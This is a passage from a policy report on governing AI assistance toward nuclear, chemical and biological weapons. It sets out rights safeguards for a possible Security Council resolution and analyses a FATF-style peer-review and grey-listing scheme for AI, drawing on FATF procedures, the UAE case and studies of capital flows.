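A crime defined by what someone asks a model would resemble the travel offence in Resolution 2178. In both cases the act is ordinary, so guilt depends on the person's purpose, which a prosecutor may try to infer from their religion or politics. A student revising chemistry and a journalist writing about the Aum Shinrikyo attacks might ask the same question about nerve agents. If asking were itself the crime, the police could arrest either of them before any court considered why they had asked.

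Rules on publication could harm researchers who make AI safer. A paper showing how to get around a model's safeguards helps the developer repair them, but a broadly worded law could treat publishing it as supplying AI for a weapon. A company or ministry embarrassed by the paper would have a motive to ask for a prosecution.

Licensing would give governments a less visible way to suppress critics. An official could delay an opposition newspaper's permit to run its own AI system, or refuse one to an open-weight developer, and cite secret evidence about weapons. Open-weight models appeal to both dissidents and terrorists because no company sees their questions. Some restrictions would therefore be sincere attempts to prevent weapons development, and outsiders would struggle to tell which ones.

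### Safeguards in the text

The Council could put limits in the binding part of the resolution, in wording like the following, which no government has proposed.

> *Decides* that, in carrying out this resolution, all States shall:
>
> (a) limit the offences and controls they adopt to AI help towards nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
>
> (b) punish a person only on proof that the person took a material step beyond asking a question, and either intended such a weapon to be made or used or knew that someone else intended this;
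>
> (c) obtain users' identities or conversations only with a court's approval in a specific case, and use them only for that case;
>
> (d) give written reasons for refusing or withdrawing a licence, and allow an appeal to an independent court;
>
> (e) exempt peaceful research, teaching, journalism and the testing of safeguards from criminal liability;
>
> and *decides also* that nothing in this resolution shall conflict with or alter obligations under human rights treaties, and that every review of it shall include a published assessment of its effects on human rights.

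The narrow scope in (a) would stop a government from citing the resolution to ban a protest movement's chatbot or prosecute "extremist" speech. The government might still do both under its own laws, but without the Council's authority.

The intent requirement in (b) would protect the student and the journalist. It would also make some prosecutions harder, because the police might have to wait until a suspect ordered material or recruited a helper. That delay is a serious drawback when the weapon is biological. The police could still investigate a worrying question and, under (c), ask a judge for the rest of the conversation. States could fine a company that recklessly released a dangerous model, without treating its engineers as terrorists.

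Judicial review under (c) and (d) would prevent blanket collection of conversations and unexplained refusals of licences. But this protection depends on independent judges, and a court convicted the Ethiopian journalists. Written reasons would still help, because foreign courts and UN reviewers could compare them with the evidence.

The research exemption would protect people who test safeguards or study pathogens from the threat of arrest. It should not depend on a university post, because many people who find flaws in AI models work alone. It also should not release anyone from the duties to test a model and secure its weights, because a developer could then avoid those duties by labelling a product as research.

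The clause on human rights treaties would prevent the resolution from overriding them under Article 103 of the UN Charter, as paragraph 5 of Resolution 1540 does for the weapons treaties. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights presumed that the Council does not intend states to violate human rights unless it clearly says so, but most UN members are outside that court's jurisdiction.

Ní Aoláin recommended a rights assessment before the Council adopts any resolution of this kind. An AI resolution should have one both before adoption and at each review. Before adoption, assessors could examine how an identity rule would affect people in a country with no data protection law. At each review, they should count prosecutions, requests for users' data and refused licences. If a state reported 200 prosecutions but no attempts to obtain weapons material, reviewers would know to check those prosecutions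 for abuse. The assessors would need to hear from lawyers and journalists as well as ministries.

Russia and China would probably resist a published assessment, as they do other outside checks. A narrow scope and a requirement to prove intent should be easier to agree on, because they also limit what the Council can demand of governments and companies. If the sponsors had to shorten the resolution to win votes, they should drop any duty to monitor users before either of those limits.

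## Peer review and grey-listing as an alternative

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has changed financial crime laws in most of the world without a treaty or a Council mandate. A group of mostly rich countries set it up in 1989. It has about 40 members, but some 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards, most of them through nine regional bodies that work the same way. FATF sends experts to examine a country, publishes their ratings, and puts countries with serious weaknesses on a list that banks worldwide consult. An AI body on the same lines would not need a Security Council vote, so no permanent member could veto it. But it would need companies to respond to its list as banks respond to FATF's.

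### From an evaluation to the grey list

FATF's standards are its 40 Recommendations, which are not legally binding. Governments that follow them make money laundering a crime, require banks to identify their customers, and collect reports of suspicious transactions. Recommendation 7 concerns freezing assets under the Council's sanctions against WMD proliferation.

In a mutual evaluation, officials from other countries rate how well a country's laws meet each Recommendation, on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant. They also rate how effective the system is in practice, from high to low, on 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers. The 1540 Committee's matrix has no equivalent of this second rating.

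Under FATF's procedures, the team sends the country a first draft on its laws about five months before visiting. The visit lasts about 13 to 16 working days, and the team can meet banks without a government official in the room. FATF's members discuss the report at least 29 weeks after the visit. According to FATF (2022), a full round of evaluations takes six years, and each country has three years to correct the weaknesses found.

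FATF refers a country to a special review group if its report meets any of these tests:

- 15 or more Recommendations on which its laws are non-compliant or only partially compliant;
- three or more such ratings among six core Recommendations, which cover the offences of money laundering and terrorist financing, terrorist asset freezes, customer checks, record-keeping and suspicious transactions;
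- low or moderate effectiveness on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, including at least two rated low;
- low effectiveness on six or more outcomes.

Recommendation 7 is not one of the six, so failing on WMD sanctions does not by itself lead to a referral. Staying outside the system does not help a country avoid review, because FATF also refers countries that refuse to take part or to publish their evaluations on time.

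Since October 2024, the group has prioritised FATF members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in broad money (roughly, cash and bank deposits). A country under review usually has 12 months to deal with its main weaknesses. If it doesn't, it agrees an action plan with deadlines, its government commits to the plan, and FATF adds it to the grey list. A country that stalls or refuses to commit can move to the black list. FATF asks governments to have their banks apply stricter checks to black-listed countries and, in the worst cases, to impose countermeasures.

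FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 jurisdictions on the grey list in June. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that four of them, Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, left the list on 30 October. The black list consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Côte d'Ivoire was already on the grey list when CTED reported the country's first convictions for terrorist financing in August 2025, so pressure from FATF may have contributed as much to those convictions as CTED's visits did.

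### The United Arab Emirates, 2020 to 2024

FATF's April 2020 evaluation of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) called for urgent action against the criminal money that the country attracts as a financial centre and trading hub, fDi Intelligence reports. The UAE had laws in place, and according to The National Law Review, the evaluators found most of the elements of a working system, but it was too new to have shown results.

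The UAE joined the grey list on 4 March 2022 (Norton Rose Fulbright's *UAE removed from the FATF grey list* (2024)). Its action plan had 15 items, according to Asian Lite's *UAE removed from FATF grey list*, and FATF wanted to see more investigations and prosecutions. In the first quarter of 2023 the authorities issued fines of more than 115 million dirhams (about $31 million), about half more than the previous year's figure. That October FATF found the plan substantially complete and approved an on-site visit, which The National's *UAE removed from Financial Action Task Force grey list after reform progress* (2024) describes as the final step before removal. The UAE left the list on 23 February 2024, less than two years after joining.

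Two years is much faster than the usual pace of national laws under Resolution 1540. But the UAE was a favourable case, since it is rich, has a capable civil service and depends on foreign business. It also had a strong incentive to raise the numbers that assessors count, and larger fines do not prove that less dirty money was passing through Dubai. The EU kept the UAE on its own list of high-risk countries until 2025, and an analyst at Moody's told BNN Bloomberg (2024) to expect relations with banks to improve gradually rather than immediately.

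Other countries have moved much more slowly. Syria and Yemen have been on the grey list since 2010, and both have had civil wars for much of that time. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) report in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* that Vietnam, which was added in 2023, had made so little progress by October 2026 that FATF put it on notice.

### What grey-listing does to money and to laws

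The FATF grey list carries no fine or trade ban. The political scientist Julia Morse attributes its effect to "market enforcement", in which banks and investors use the list as an easy way to judge risk and move their business elsewhere, and governments then change their laws to win it back. In a 2019 article, she found that listing made countries more likely to criminalise terrorist financing as FATF prescribes.

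The best-known estimate of the financial cost of grey-listing comes from an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), which used quarterly data on emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. Listed countries also tend to have other problems that drive investors away, so Kida and Paetzold had to separate the effect of listing from the effects of those problems. They used a statistical method called lasso to choose control variables from 2,842 candidates. They selected the variables that best predicted capital inflows and then those that best predicted listing, and controlled for both sets in an ordinary regression.

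They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.6% to 10.5%. In a country with a GDP of $50 billion a quarter, about $3.8 billion less foreign money would arrive each quarter. This does not mean that the economy would shrink by 7.6%. The estimate compared the three quarters before and after listing, and it fell to 4.8% when the comparison used only one quarter on each side. Only 28 of the 81 countries in the main analysis had been grey-listed.

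*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a newer working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, found a much smaller effect. It used similar methods on 86 countries, 45 of which had been grey-listed, and found that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. A comparison of flows just before and just after FATF published its list showed a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Removal from the list restored only 40% to 70% of the lost flows. The newer estimate is probably the safer guide, because it covers more listed countries and two different methods gave similar answers.

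Some earlier studies found even weaker effects. According to Kida and Paetzold, a 2009 study of 38 tax havens found that listing had little systematic effect on bank flows, and a 2016 study found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments but did not consistently send fewer.

Lagarda and Verastegui point out that none of these estimates shows that listing reduces crime. They also cite work by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues arguing that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. FATF's own 2022 review found a gap between law and practice. It reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012, but 97% of those assessed had low or moderate ratings for how well banks and other businesses prevented money laundering.

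The effect may also weaken in Britain. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that since 30 June 2026, a FATF listing has automatically triggered enhanced checks by British firms only for countries on the black list. Firms must still consider the risk of dealing with grey-listed countries, but they have more freedom to judge it low.

### Complaints about FATF, and its replies

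One complaint is that about 40 members write the rules for 200 jurisdictions and treat themselves more leniently. No G7 country has ever been on the grey list. *Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports an experiment in which researchers posed as customers who wanted to set up anonymous companies. Firms in rich countries were less likely to ask for proper identification than firms in tax havens, many of which had faced the threat of listing. The result suggests that outside pressure works and that the rule-makers had escaped it.

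FATF can reply that it has listed its own members, including Turkey and South Africa, and that all members that meet the referral tests now go straight to active review. It also describes the process as peer-led, with experts from a country's own region. When FATF revised its criteria, Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, said FATF should also apply higher standards to the international financial centres that continue to facilitate illicit flows (RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024)).

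Poor countries have the fewest officials to carry out a plan and can least afford to lose foreign money. FATF (2024) expects its new criteria to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the current round. It said it would not prioritise least developed countries unless it agreed that they posed a significant risk. The procedures issued that month were stricter for those with more than $10 billion in broad money, sparing such a country only if the review group agreed that it did *not* pose a significant risk. Because FATF works by consensus, a few objectors could keep such a country under review.

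Charities have suffered both from governments that used FATF's rules to restrict them and from cautious banks. Recommendation 8 used to describe non-profit organisations as "particularly vulnerable" to terrorist abuse, which gave governments a reason to regulate all of them. Banks often found it cheaper to close a charity's account than to investigate its work in a war zone. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, an American association, about two-thirds of US charities working abroad reported trouble with banks.

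FATF dropped the phrase in 2016 and revised the Recommendation again in 2023 to say that governments should apply only measures proportionate to the risk they have identified. It also adds cautions to its listings. *International cooperation*, a page from Finland's financial regulator, Finanssivalvonta, includes FATF's request that stricter checks on Myanmar not disrupt humanitarian aid, legitimate charities or money sent home by migrants. The cautions help, but banks still have a financial reason to turn away honest charities, because doing so usually costs them nothing, while handling terrorist money can bring a huge fine.

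### Certifying jurisdictions for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar system for AI. States would found an International AI Organization, which would set minimum standards and certify jurisdictions that enforced them. National regulators would license individual companies and models, and the organisation would check the regulators. The proposal leaves out military AI.

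Uncertified jurisdictions would face trade restrictions. Member states would ban imports of goods from these jurisdictions if AI was used anywhere in the goods' supply chains. They could also refuse to export specialised chips there. Certification could require a state to apply both rules, so each new member would enlarge the market that outsiders lost. Civil aviation has a milder version of this system. The United States assesses whether foreign governments oversee their airlines properly, and airlines from countries that fail the assessment may not add new routes to the United States.

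Researchers have continued to cite the idea, including in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). The 2024 paper shares several authors with the proposal, so it is weak evidence of wider support. No group of governments is publicly known to have started building the organisation.

The proposal would be hard to enforce because a customs officer can see where a shipment of shoes was made but not whether the factory used an uncertified model to design them. Applying the ban to everything would make it enormous, while applying it only to AI products would miss models that developers give away. For weapons of mass destruction, a narrower certificate would be easier to run. It could cover whether a state requires developers to test for covered capabilities and secure model weights, and requires DNA suppliers to screen orders.

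### What could take the place of banks

Banks are good enforcers because there are thousands of them, most can afford to lose a small country's business, and nearly all need access to dollars. An AI body would have to find its enforcers among suppliers, which are far fewer and mostly based in the two countries it would most need to judge.

Withholding advanced chips would hurt a state that wanted to train frontier models or host large data centres, but only slowly, because the chips already installed would keep working for years. It would barely affect a state with no such plans. The United States already restricts chip exports for its own strategic reasons, so many governments would suspect that a safety list was the same policy under another name.

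Cloud companies could act much faster, by refusing new customers in a listed country or demanding proof of identity. A few American firms dominate the business outside China, and like banks, they have accounts, payment records and compliance departments. They would probably also repeat the banks' mistakes. If checking a university in Nairobi cost more than the university paid for computing time, the company would close the account.

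Cutting off a listed country's access to closed models would be the worst choice. People there would turn to open-weight models, which no company monitors for dangerous requests, so the penalty could increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

The threat of losing market access would put the most pressure on states whose companies sell AI models. The EU can already restrict a model that breaks its AI Act, and a developer that lost hundreds of millions of potential customers would ask its own government to get certified. But this would not work against a server operator that hosts a dangerous open-weight model for free. For biological weapons, companies that sell synthetic DNA and the machines that make it may be better enforcers than anyone in the AI industry. They could require extra checks on buyers in jurisdictions that have no screening law, and no one would lose access to ordinary software.

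### Founding the body without the United States or China

FATF's founders included the United States, Britain, Japan and the other main financial centres of the time. Russia joined in 2003, China in 2007 and India in 2010, once staying outside had become a disadvantage. An AI body without the United States would lack the kind of leverage that FATF gained from including the main financial centres.

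The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada could still start a peer-review and grey-listing scheme. They have large markets, respected testing institutes and companies that are essential to the chip supply chain. They would first have to agree on what to certify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the twenty address the same four functions, but in very different ways. Seventeen define which general-purpose models their rules cover, but only the EU and South Korea base the definition on a property of the model and add a numerical threshold. Mutual recognition of a few safety tests would therefore be a more realistic start than a common rulebook. American developers might want the certificate for their sales in Europe, but the Trump administration would probably treat a penalty on American models as a trade dispute.

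Without China, the body could certify most closed frontier models but would have no influence over the leading open-weight ones. It would also look like the exclusive "small circles" that China's ambassador criticised at the Council. If the United States and China both stayed out, the body could still publish evaluations and help smaller states write laws, but a bad rating would do little harm to the leading developers.

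### The two routes compared

The table compares a mandate supervised like Resolution 1540 with an AI body modelled on FATF.

| | Council mandate | Peer review and a grey list |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Binds states at once, but national laws may take decades | Years to create; FATF published its first blacklist 11 years after its founding. Can then change a willing country's practice in two to four years |
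| Reach | All 193 UN members | Any state that needs what the founders can withhold |
| Checking | States' own reports, with visits by invitation | Outside experts examine laws and results |
| Penalty | None unless the Council acts again | Lost business, which also hurts people who did nothing wrong |
| Legitimacy | Fifteen states decide under a Charter that all accepted | A small group judges others with no legal authority over them |
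| Resistance to a veto | Any permanent member can block it | States can start without a rival's permission, but a few members can block later decisions |

No FATF member has a formal veto, and the body's procedures make obstruction harder. A recommendation agreed by the regional group that reviews a country stands unless FATF's members reach a consensus to change it. According to news reports from 2018, Pakistan's listing went ahead once China and Saudi Arabia dropped their opposition, leaving Turkey as the only objector.

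Powerful members are still hard to punish. FATF has never put Russia on either list, although Ukraine has repeatedly asked it to. It did suspend Russia's membership in February 2023, and *FATF Public Statements* (2026), from Malta's financial intelligence agency (FIAU), reports that the suspension was still in force three years later. The Security Council could not suspend a permanent member this way, because that member could veto the recommendation.

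### Using both

The Council and FATF already support each other. In Resolution 1617 of July 2005, a Chapter VII resolution on sanctions against Al-Qaida and the Taliban, the Council "strongly urges" all states to implement FATF's standards. The phrase creates no legal duty, but it let FATF present its rules as having the whole Council's support. China voted for the resolution two years before it became a full member of FATF. FATF's evaluators, in turn, rate how well each country carries out the financial sanctions the Council requires, which the Council's own committees cannot do.

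For AI, the Council could bind states to the duties it can agree on, such as the criminal offence and perhaps DNA screening, and urge them to follow a peer-review body's standards on testing and model security. The body would assess how well states meet both the duties and the standards. It could first write its standards and try them out among willing states, so the Council would have a working example to endorse. If a permanent member vetoed the endorsement, the reviews would continue.

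A binding duty could also protect the penalties under world trade rules, which restrict import bans but make an exception for measures that a state takes under its UN Charter obligations to maintain peace and security. A state could rely on this exception if the Council required states not to import from suppliers that skip DNA screening. Its argument would be much weaker if the Council only used the word "urges", as it did in Resolution 1617, because the exception covers obligations.

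However, Council support would make the body's faults more serious. Governments that objected to fifteen states writing their laws would object even more if the details came from a body they had not joined. The founders could answer part of this objection by giving regional groups seats from the start and reviewing themselves first. They could also give priority, as FATF now does, to the countries that matter most, here those with leading developers, large data centres or DNA suppliers. To avoid what happened to charities, the list should specify which services companies should restrict and which they should keep providing to universities, hospitals and small developers.
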